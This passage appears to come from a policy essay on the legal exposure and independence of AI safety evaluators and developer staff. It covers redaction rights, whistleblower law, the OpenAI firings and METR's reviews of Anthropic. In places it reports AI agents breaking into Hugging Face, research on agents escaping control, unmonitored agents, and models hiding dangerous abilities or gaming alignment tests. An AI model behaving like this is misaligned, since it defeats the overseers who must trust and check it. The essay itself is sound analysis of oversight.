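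Anthropic's agreement with METR meets some of these conditions, since it gives METR's team employee-like access and gives Anthropic no veto. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). For the assessment that METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider power than the letter would allow. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

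That assessment found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On 27 November, a House of Commons committee asked the company to explain the redactions. A week later, White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive (White 2026). White accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work. An evaluator's right to publish without a developer's veto is valuable, but it does not ensure that outsiders, including a parliament, can check the evidence.

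OpenAI's agreements are more restrictive. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce can tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly.

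*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule reduces the risk that Apollo will publish an employee's mistake as fact, but it also lets OpenAI suppress an employee's truthful statement if no document supports it. Apollo's main protection is that it may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

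OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before anyone published them. A short delay is reasonable when the report would show criminals how to exploit an unfixed flaw. It is harder to justify when the flaw concerns how the company trains or supervises a model, since outsiders could not exploit the information in the same way.

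Goodfire's arrangement is the hardest to reconcile with the letter's demand for independence. Its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Such work may make models safer, but the public should not give it as much weight as an independent report.

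Transluce's published summary of its terms mentions no promise by OpenAI not to sue and no indemnity (a promise to cover an evaluator's legal costs or losses). Transluce takes no payment for the pilot, so if OpenAI sued it for revealing a secret, it would have to pay for its defense with money from elsewhere. The risk is probably small while OpenAI wants credit for inviting evaluators in, but it would grow if a report seriously damaged the company.

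Developers can reasonably refuse to give evaluators full immunity, because an evaluator could then give their training methods to a competitor without being sued. A narrower promise would deal with most of the problem. The developer could keep the right to sue over secrets that an evaluator deliberately disclosed outside the agreed process, but give up claims over the evaluator's conclusions and over any text the developer had already reviewed. It could also agree to pay the evaluator's legal costs in any lawsuit the developer loses against it.

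## What legal risks do a developer's own safety staff run?

Safety staff at an AI developer rarely have to pay damages themselves, because an injured person normally sues the company. They are more likely to lose their jobs, and their written warnings can become the best evidence against their employer. A few could be personally liable, mainly those who cause harm through their own carelessness, neglect their duties as officers, lie to a regulator or commit a crime.

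### Why claimants usually sue the company

Common-law courts hold employers liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was not at fault. Suppose that in the hospital case the developer's own tester had found that a simple trick defeated the model's safeguards, but carelessly recorded the test as a pass. The patient's husband could sue the tester as well as the company, because being an employee does not excuse her from liability. But the company has far more money, and he may be able to sue it without identifying which employee made the mistake.

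If he sued the tester anyway, her employer would probably pay. California's Labor Code requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their jobs, and employees cannot waive this right. English law gives employees less formal protection. In 1957 the House of Lords let an employer recover damages from a lorry driver who had reversed into a colleague, but insurers later agreed among themselves not to pursue such claims unless the employee had colluded or acted deliberately.

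An employer can pay a legal bill, but it could not have served the six-year sentences that the L'Aquila scientists first received.

### When staff are personally liable

A researcher who merely fails to notice a danger can argue, as an outside evaluator can, that she owed strangers no duty of care, though that argument is harder to make if her own test caused the harm. Claims for lost money are less of a threat. In 1998 the House of Lords held that the managing director of a small English company was not liable for its careless profit forecasts, because he had not personally taken responsibility for them towards the customers.

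Officers and directors also owe duties to the company. Many AI developers are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts expect directors to set up some way of hearing about the company's most serious risks. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after its contaminated ice cream killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2023 another Delaware judge held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas of responsibility, and that this includes passing serious warnings upwards.

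A head of safety who is an officer and hides an alarming test result could therefore face a shareholder lawsuit. But the shareholders would have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness, and any damages would go to the company, not the people the model harmed. Ordinary researchers do not have this duty.

Lying to a regulator is a more serious risk for technical staff, because they often write the answers the regulator receives. Knowingly making a materially false statement to a US federal agency is a crime. In 2017 a judge sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison. He had helped design software that cut a car's pollution only when it detected an emissions test. An engineer who trained a model to hide a dangerous ability during a government test would be in much the same legal position.

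In 2021 prosecutors charged Mark Forkner, a Boeing pilot, with deceiving the aviation regulator about flight-control software on the 737 Max, after two crashes had killed 346 people. A jury acquitted him in 2022. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him how the software had changed. A safety researcher who passes on a colleague's wrong figure in good faith could make the same defence.

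SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. The company pays any fines under the law.

American law can also punish executives for dangers they did not know about. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. That rule depends on particular statutes, such as food and drug law, and no comparable statute appears to cover AI models. Without one, prosecutors would have to use general criminal law, as Brazilian prosecutors did against the engineers who certified the dam at Brumadinho.

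### How an internal warning becomes evidence

In an American civil case, each side can require the other to hand over relevant internal documents, including chat messages. Courts normally exclude statements made outside the courtroom, but a claimant suing a company can use an employee's statement as evidence against it if the statement concerned her work and she made it while employed there. A safety researcher's memo usually meets both conditions.

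Suppose a researcher at the developer wrote in a memo, two weeks before the release, that the model's safeguards were easy to defeat and that "this could cause mass harm". The patient's husband would first use the memo to show that the attack was foreseeable and that a careful company would have done something about it. If the company had told customers that the safeguards were robust, he would also use the memo as evidence against that claim.

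The memo could also increase the damages. In California, a claimant can win punitive damages by proving malice, oppression or fraud with clear and convincing evidence. Against a corporation, the claimant must generally trace the misconduct to an officer, a director or a manager with real authority over policy. The husband therefore has a much better case for punitive damages if the memo reached the chief executive, who replied that the launch date could not move. A memo that stayed in a junior engineer's folder may show only that the company handled warnings badly.

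A memo doesn't prove that its author was right. "Could cause mass harm" might mean a chance of one in three or one in 10,000, and the husband's lawyer has no reason to explain which. If a researcher states how likely she thinks the harm is, what she tested and what she recommends, her warning is more useful to her managers and harder to exaggerate in court.

The company can use the same memo in its defence if it took the warning seriously. A record showing that managers delayed the release, repaired the safeguards and tested them again is good evidence of reasonable care. American courts generally don't let a claimant use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make them. But many courts do not extend this protection to the internal investigation that led to the repairs.

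Companies' lawyers know how internal documents look to a jury. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), filed in support of Meta, describes common advice that employees should not write conclusions such as "this is negligence", even in notes. That advice is sensible because negligence is a legal question and a researcher's opinion on it is worth little. Advice to leave out a test result would be much harder to defend.

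### What lawyers can keep secret

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If a researcher asks the company's lawyer whether a test result must be reported to the state, the company can usually withhold the question and the answer, but not the result. Sending the lawyer a copy of an ordinary safety memo does not make the memo privileged.

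Two rulings in a lawsuit by authors whose books Meta had used to train AI show how closely judges distinguish legal advice from business matters. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a company may withhold single sentences or paragraphs of legal advice from a document that is mostly about business. In a later ruling, the court rejected redactions to entries by an employee who was not a lawyer. He had changed an item's status to "LEGAL_REVIEW", but the judge found that he was just carrying out a business compliance policy.

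When a researcher confides in the company's lawyer, the attorney-client privilege belongs to the company, not to her. The lawyer represents the company, which may later choose to disclose the conversation to prosecutors. If she fears she is personally at risk, she needs advice from her own lawyer.

Privilege also has a crime-fraud exception. A client who uses a lawyer's advice to commit a crime or fraud cannot keep that advice secret. Some courts apply the exception to other serious misconduct, such as destroying evidence.

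### Meta's research on young users

Judges have disagreed about how these rules apply to Meta's research on teenagers. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health. Many families and states later sued, and the states accused Meta of hiding what it knew. Its researchers' findings and its lawyers' part in shaping them therefore became important evidence.

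Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia summarised four documents in her October 2025 *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. They contained chats in which Meta researchers described their lawyers' advice, and dated from between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced federal litigation. In two of them, the researchers reported advice to remove material showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use it. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health, and the fourth concerned a presentation for executives on harmful content that teenagers saw.

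Williams ordered Meta to hand over all four. She rejected the District's argument that Meta had given up its privilege when an executive publicly denied burying research. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had followed its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability, which she thought fell within the crime-fraud exception. She stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

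Two California courts examined the same documents in January 2026 and refused to apply the exception. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) describes the federal court's reasoning, which depended on whether earlier drafts survived. Meta had already produced seven versions of one study. It had also kept the versions of a slide deck that predated its lawyers' suggested changes, some of which the researchers made. The court let Meta withhold the lawyers' advice but ordered it to produce the earlier drafts so that the states could compare them. If the drafts did not exist, the states could ask again.

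The Los Angeles court went further, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice explained in their brief. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on how to direct future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. The other side can still tell a jury that the company changed or withheld the research.

Meta asked the District of Columbia's highest court to overturn Williams's order. The court refused in July 2026 because her ruling was not a "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That standard is hard to meet, so the court was not endorsing her reasoning when it refused.

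Williams's test is too broad if it covers any advice that makes liability harder to prove, since lawyers give such advice every day. The Californian approach is more precise and gives claimants the evidence they most need. But comparing drafts requires an earlier draft, and there won't be one if a lawyer persuades a company not to run a study at all. An AI developer's lawyer could likewise advise against testing whether a model helps people make nerve gas. A claimant could then prove that nobody ran the test, but might never learn why.

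The dispute returned in August 2026, during a trial of four states' claims in Oakland. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, was expected to testify that in-house lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused a blanket ban on his testimony about the lawyers. In her view, a lawyer who comments on ongoing research is giving business advice, which is not privileged. But she protected one document that consisted entirely of a lawyer's legal opinion.

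Gonzalez Rogers also doubted whether Sattizahn's evidence was relevant, because he had studied virtual reality and the case was about social media. Five days later Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The Oakland jury therefore never decided whether Meta had hidden its findings. It had already heard another former employee, the engineering director Arturo Béjar, testify that Meta consistently put profits before safety.

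If other judges adopt Gonzalez Rogers's view, an AI developer could not keep a lawyer's edits to a dangerous-capability report secret merely by saying the edits reduced legal risk. But her remarks do not bind other courts, and the Los Angeles court had taken nearly the opposite view of the same kind of advice.

### Who may report a danger, and to whom?

A researcher whose managers ignore her warning may want to take it to someone else. Whistleblower laws protect her from retaliation only if they cover both the kind of problem she reports and the person she reports it to.

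According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the California law protects all employees who report that a developer has violated its requirements. For reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, it protects only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety researchers probably qualify, though the definition is ambiguous, and a sales engineer who discovered the same risk probably would not. Early drafts would have covered more people, including contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

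The danger also has to count as a catastrophic risk, which under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. A researcher who warned that a model might help someone shut down one hospital could go unprotected, unless the developer had also broken a law.

A covered employee can report such a risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not use a contract to stop these reports. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, these developers have to update the whistleblower every month and share the reports with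 officers and directors at least quarterly.

California's SB 53 protects disclosures only to listed recipients, and outside evaluators are not among them. The law therefore does not protect a researcher who tells METR about a catastrophic risk, though it would protect her if she told the attorney general the same thing. This is strange when the company has invited METR to look for such risks. A law could protect disclosures to evaluators whom the developer has already given access, but protecting disclosures to anyone who claims to be an evaluator would make it too easy to leak trade secrets.

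New York's RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers from January 2027, operates alongside the state's general whistleblower law. That law covers current and former employees, as well as individual contractors. They may report conduct that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. But they must report it to a supervisor or a public body, which excludes METR.

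Illinois, whose SB 315 will require outside audits of large developers, also has a general whistleblower law that covers reports of serious dangers to public health or safety. This includes reports to a supervisor at an organisation that has a contract with the employer, if that supervisor tells the employer about them. A worker in Illinois could argue that a manager at an embedded evaluator counts as such a supervisor. No court appears to have considered this argument, and it would not help a worker who wanted the evaluator to keep her report from the company.

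EU law protects a wider group, including contractors, trainees and job applicants, but they must be reporting a breach of EU law. Since August 2026 the law has explicitly covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can report inside the company or to an authority. They can also go public if those reports produce no adequate response in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. A private conversation with an evaluator would normally be protected only if the company had appointed the evaluator to receive such reports.

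### The OpenAI dismissals

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, citing a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety.

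The dispute partly concerned METR. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI afterwards let METR and another group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of the incident. Korbak was the technical contact for that investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was being fired because of how he communicated with METR, but had not said what he did wrong. According to Chan, Korbak replied that "talking to METR" was his job.

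Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said OpenAI had fired her over access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it. Both accounts appear in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

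OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also supported the researchers' recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment.

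Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not publicly identified the information it says the three mishandled. It may have good reasons to keep the details confidential, but those would not justify refusing to tell Korbak which of his conversations had broken the rules, if that is what happened. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that the episode shows AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

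Most Californian employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, so the researchers would need to show that OpenAI dismissed them for an unlawful reason. SB 53 would apply only if California law governed their contracts. Talking to METR would not be enough to gain the law's protection, but warning a manager about a catastrophic risk might be. If they proved that such a warning contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

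Under that rule, a vague explanation would hurt OpenAI in court. The company would have to produce its investigation and say which policies each researcher had broken. But if it could show that they had shared secrets without permission, their good intentions towards METR would probably not protect them.

None of the three appears to have sued by early December. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

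## Does fear of liability distort warnings and dangerous-capability reports?

Fear of liability can lead an expert to warn too often or too rarely, depending on which mistake would expose her to more liability. It can also make her reports vaguer. Credit rating agencies seem to have become more cautious after a 2010 American law made them easier to sue. Commercial secrecy and the lack of good tests explain the gaps in AI evaluators' published reports at least as well as fear of liability does.

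### When is a warning worth giving?

Take the geologist watching the rock face again. Let p be the probability that the rock falls, M the cost of a missed warning and F the cost of a false alarm. To keep things simple, assume that a correct warning prevents all the harm and costs nothing. If she says nothing, the expected cost is pM. If she warns, it is (1 − p)F, because the warning turns out to be a false alarm whenever the rock stays in place. She should therefore warn when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

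p > F/(F + M)

Suppose that society loses 1 unit from a false alarm about an AI model, mostly because it delays a release, and 99 from a missed warning. The evaluator should then warn whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. But she may decide based on her own losses. If she would lose 5 units from either mistake, perhaps because a false alarm would anger the developer that gives her access, she waits until the chance reaches 50 per cent. If she would lose 1 unit from a false alarm but 495 from a missed warning, because victims might sue, she warns at about 0.2 per cent.

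In this example, waiting too long is much worse than warning too readily. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of causing harm. An evaluator with a 50 per cent threshold stays silent, and society's expected loss is 19.8 units, compared with 0.8 if the evaluator had given a warning. Now suppose the chance is only 0.5 per cent. An evaluator who fears victims' lawsuits gives a warning, and the expected loss is about 1 unit, compared with about 0.5 under silence. It would take 38 needless warnings like this to do as much damage as staying silent once in the first case. In practice it might take fewer, because people stop listening to an evaluator who keeps raising false alarms.

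Only the ratio of F to M affects the threshold. If the evaluator bore one hundredth of society's costs from each mistake, she would still warn at 1 per cent. But she would have less reason to pay for better tests, because she would lose less from a mistake. Liability can therefore improve an evaluator's work even if it also distorts her threshold.

In theory, negligence law should not skew the threshold for warning, because it punishes carelessness, not error. An evaluator who carefully estimated the risk at half a per cent and said nothing should win in court. But she may not trust a jury to agree after a disaster, and she would have to pay her lawyers even if it did.

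At present, most AI evaluators probably have more to fear from losing access to models than from victims' lawsuits. That fear could discourage them from issuing warnings, but concern for their reputation gives them a reason to issue them, since few evaluators' reputations would recover from missing a catastrophe.

### Reports that avoid the choice

In the model, an evaluator must either warn or stay silent, but real evaluators can also hedge. Suppose one writes that serious misuse "cannot be ruled out", and that she loses only 0.5 units whether or not a disaster follows. Her loss is small because she mentioned the possibility of a disaster without predicting one.

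At a 20 per cent chance of harm, an evaluator who would lose 5 units for either a false alarm or a missed harm expects to lose 4 by warning and 1 by staying silent. An evaluator who fears claims from victims expects to lose 0.8 by warning and 99 by staying silent. The first would therefore choose silence over a warning and the second would choose to warn, but both would do better with the vague report, from which the developer learns very little.

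Verbal grades of risk can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describes various dangers as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". Such words are a fair way to express a judgment that nobody can calculate. But unless a company attaches numbers to them, one reader may take "very unlikely" to mean 5 per cent and another 0.1 per cent, and the two would disagree about whether the risk exceeds a threshold of 1 per cent.

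An evaluator can also reduce her risk of liability by agreeing to test less. If she tests only a model's hacking skills, nobody can easily blame her for missing its knowledge of pathogens. Avoiding tests that might reveal a danger may protect her further, because some duties to warn begin only when the expert recognises the danger. American forecasters, for example, had to warn pilots of severe turbulence only once they had identified it. And since written warnings can become evidence in court, she may report her most serious findings by telephone. The developer's managers might act on them, but staff who join later will not know why the managers did so.

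All of these choices can be honest, because some results are ambiguous and two weeks is too short to test for everything. Readers can therefore seldom tell from a report's wording whether fear of a lawsuit influenced it.

### Italian seismologists after the convictions

The L'Aquila convictions of 2012 look like a natural test of this question, because few experts have ever faced six years in prison over their advice. Many scientists expected their colleagues to become guarded, and according to KQED's *What Can We Learn from the Italian Earthquake Trial?*, seismologists everywhere would rather avoid any risk of going to court. These expectations are weak evidence of how scientists later behaved.

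It is not obvious how fear of liability would have changed Italian scientists' behavior. The trial judge had punished scientists for reassuring the public, so a seismologist could protect herself either by warning more often or by saying nothing in public. The 2014 acquittals suggested a third option, which was to brief officials and let them speak to the public.

Any increase in warnings could also be explained more simply, because officials who remember the earthquake will be quicker to warn even if nobody can sue them. The same problem arises with Mount Ontake, where Japan's meteorological agency had both a lawsuit and the deaths to consider when it tightened its threshold.

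Scientists can fear liability even where the legal risk is small. According to KQED, science policy analyst Roger Pielke Jr. thinks the precedents that protect American weather forecasters would probably protect other scientific forecasters too. If he is right, an American seismologist who fell silent because of L'Aquila faced little risk of liability.

### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

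Credit rating agencies offer better data. The largest are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. They assess how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and grade company bonds from AAA down to D. The higher grades are called "investment grade" and the rest "speculative", which serves as a warning to investors. Errors in the two directions carry unequal legal risk, because investors who lose money on a highly rated bond may sue, but they have little reason to sue over a low rating on a company that stays solvent.

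Congress increased those penalties in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the financial crisis. Agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Claimants therefore had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. The Act let them sue if the agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly.

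*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared 18,606 rating announcements from the four and a half years before the Act with 8,019 from the 22 months after it. The study left out financial companies and adjusted for differences in the other companies' profits, debts and size, among other things.

A false alarm here is a speculative-grade rating on a bond that does not default within a year. After the Act, the odds of a false alarm were 1.84 times as high, which raised the probability for an average bond by about 14 percentage points. Investors also seemed to take downgrades less seriously. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02 per cent around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65 per cent after it. The response to upgrades did not change.

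The odds of a false alarm rose about eightfold in industries where Fitch had few customers, and by about a third elsewhere. Earlier research suggested that Moody's and S&P guarded their reputations more carefully in those industries because they faced less competition. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the agencies were lowering ratings to protect themselves.

Their count of false alarms is less informative than it sounds. Defaults are rare, so almost every speculative rating counts as a false alarm, including a sensible one. The geologist who correctly warns of a one in ten chance of a rockfall would usually be counted as raising a false alarm too. The unadjusted share of false alarms fell after the Act, from 44.8 to 39.2 per cent, as the economy recovered. The increase appears only after adjusting for companies' improving finances, so it depends on that adjustment being right. The weaker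 reaction to downgrades is better evidence because it does not depend on the definition of a false alarm.

The study also cannot show whether the Act prevented missed warnings, which was much of its purpose. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, before or after the Act. The sample did not include the complex mortgage investments whose collapse did the most to discredit the agencies.

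The 2010 Act changed more than the agencies' liability. It also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, to punish them, at a time when they were trying to repair their reputations after the crisis. The Act also removed an exemption that had let companies give rating agencies private information without making it public, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017). An agency that receives less private information will issue less informative downgrades even if nobody can sue it. However, the agencies argued that losing the exemption would make little difference to the information they could get.

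The agencies' response to another part of the Act is clearer evidence that liability mattered, because they were reacting to one specific legal risk. That part made them liable as experts for ratings included in the documents that companies file with the SEC when they sell new bonds. The agencies promptly refused to let companies include their ratings. The market for bonds backed by pools of loans froze, and the SEC suspended the new rule for those bonds, as Dimitrov and colleagues recount.

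Later studies disagree about whether the extra caution did harm. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, found that low-rated companies borrowed and invested less after the Act than similar companies without ratings. But Basnet, Blomkvist and colleagues (2026), in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, found that companies became choosier about takeovers and that investors responded better to the ones they made. Stricter law for rating agencies may have prevented some bad takeovers along with some good investments.

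### Therapists who must warn

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university clinic in California, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling his therapist that he intended to. The clinicians had urged him to continue treatment, told the police and tried to have him committed, but they had not warned Tarasoff. In 1976 California's highest court ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people their patients threaten. Other states then adopted different rules at different times.

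Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, used those differences to estimate the effect of such laws on homicide. The method compares changes over time within each state, so lasting differences between states do not distort the result. Laws that made warnings mandatory appeared to raise the homicide rate by 0.4 per 100,000 people, or 5 per cent. The estimate held up under different statistical models and tests for spurious results. Edwards suggests that some patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence because they know a therapist may have to report what they say.

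An effect this large is hard to believe. If the people whose treatment these laws might disrupt commit one homicide in ten, they would have to commit 50 per cent more to raise the total by 5 per cent. Something else may have raised homicides in the states that adopted the laws. American homicide rates rose and fell sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, and by different amounts in different states, partly because of the trade in crack cocaine. Comparing each state with its own past does not remove these influences. Economists have also since shown that such comparisons can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect grows or fades. These objections make the 5 per cent figure unreliable, though they do not prove Edwards wrong.

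Legal duties can also distort therapists' choices whether or not this estimate is right. *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* points out that a warning always discharges the duty, which gives a therapist a possible defence if she is later sued for not committing the patient to hospital. A therapist worried about her own liability might therefore issue a warning when committing the patient would have kept the victim safer.

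An AI evaluator with a duty to warn the public could face a similar problem, because a developer, like a patient, can choose what to reveal. The developer might give the evaluator less access or put less in writing. The evaluator could also meet her duty by issuing a public warning that nobody can act on, when a private conversation with the developer's engineers would have led them to fix the fault.

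### What shaped METR's reviews?

In a review for METR in October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

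Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, which contained examples the company had withheld from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Readers of the public report therefore got too favourable an impression of the monitoring, but the reason is less clear. Anthropic has said in general terms that it withholds information that is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Examples of weak monitoring could fit either description. They could also help someone suing the company, but that is only a possible motive for withholding them.

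Fear of liability does not appear to have shaped METR's review. Courts have punished experts for reassurance more than for anything else, so a lawyer would have wanted METR to criticise Anthropic's evidence and leave out its own view that the risk was low. METR published both the criticism and that view. Its May review of Anthropic's case on automated research had also combined criticism with agreement.

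Hedging in METR's other reports is not necessarily defensive either. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to test the model, hoping to set a quick upper limit on what it could do. The model solved some that no previously tested public model had, and METR concluded that it could not set the limit without writing more hard tasks. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. These qualifications would make it hard for a claimant to build a case on the conclusion, but they were accurate.

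Cotra gives a more general reason for cautious wording. Companies publish models' scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. An evaluator would therefore have to hedge even with complete immunity from liability.

Anthropic's redactions also fit a commercial explanation better than a legal one. In METR's report on agents escaping control, the four companies redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Anthropic's heavy redactions came in the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. If Anthropic had mainly feared lawsuits from victims, the heavier redactions would probably have been in the report on agents escaping control. Two reports written under different agreements are weak evidence, but a rival company would gain more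 from the material redacted in the November assessment.

METR's decision to leave some hard-to-defend criticisms out of the report on agents looks more like legal caution about defamation, but any careful editor would also have cut them.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, worries more about METR's ties to the industry. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. In the warning model, such friendships make a false alarm worse for the evaluator personally, as does fear of losing access, and protection from lawsuits would not change that. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic's reports suggests that the ties have not silenced it, though they may have softened its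 conclusions in ways that outsiders cannot see.

### Can liability make reports better?

Liability might also correct an existing distortion. The evaluator in the earlier example would lose 5 units from either mistake, so she waits for a 50 per cent chance of harm before warning. If a new law let victims sue her, adding 490 units to her loss from a missed warning, her threshold would fall to 5/(5 + 495), or 1 per cent, which is what society wants. But the same law would make an evaluator with no reason to fear the developer warn far too often. Whether more liability would help therefore depends on how strongly developers already influence the people who test their models.

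Some evidence suggests that outside pressure can improve experts' work. Dimitrov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Cheng and Neamtiu, which found that rating agencies became more accurate and issued more timely downgrades after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed in response to corporate accounting scandals. But the agencies also faced closer regulatory scrutiny and angry investors at the time, so the study is better evidence of the effect of pressure in general than of the effect of lawsuits.

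Dodd-Frank may also have made it harder for companies to shop for a favourable credit rating. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies near the line between investment and speculative grade became less likely to seek a third rating, typically from Fitch, to support a new bond. An AI developer that can choose among several evaluators could similarly shop for a favourable evaluation.

Anthropic's August report shows that a company can admit embarrassing failures even when doing so might help people suing it. The company raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also revealed that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback. About 50,000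 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists other disclosures from the report, including that unrestricted agents had run unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk may have encouraged this candour. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had also filed a registration document with the SEC by late October. A company that sells shares to the public can be liable to investors it misleads. Anthropic may also have disclosed the failures because it thought the public should know. Its admissions cannot show whether fear of liability distorted its reports, since nobody outside the company can compare them with anything it left out.

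More liability for missed warnings would not stop evaluators from hedging. In the example above, an evaluator who would lose 495 for a missed warning still does best with the vague report, as long as she loses only 0.5 by giving it. A law would also have to penalize vagueness or failure to test. Dodd-Frank partly did this by making liability depend on whether an agency had investigated properly, which gives an expert a reason to look for bad news instead of avoiding it.

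### Measuring the effect on AI evaluators

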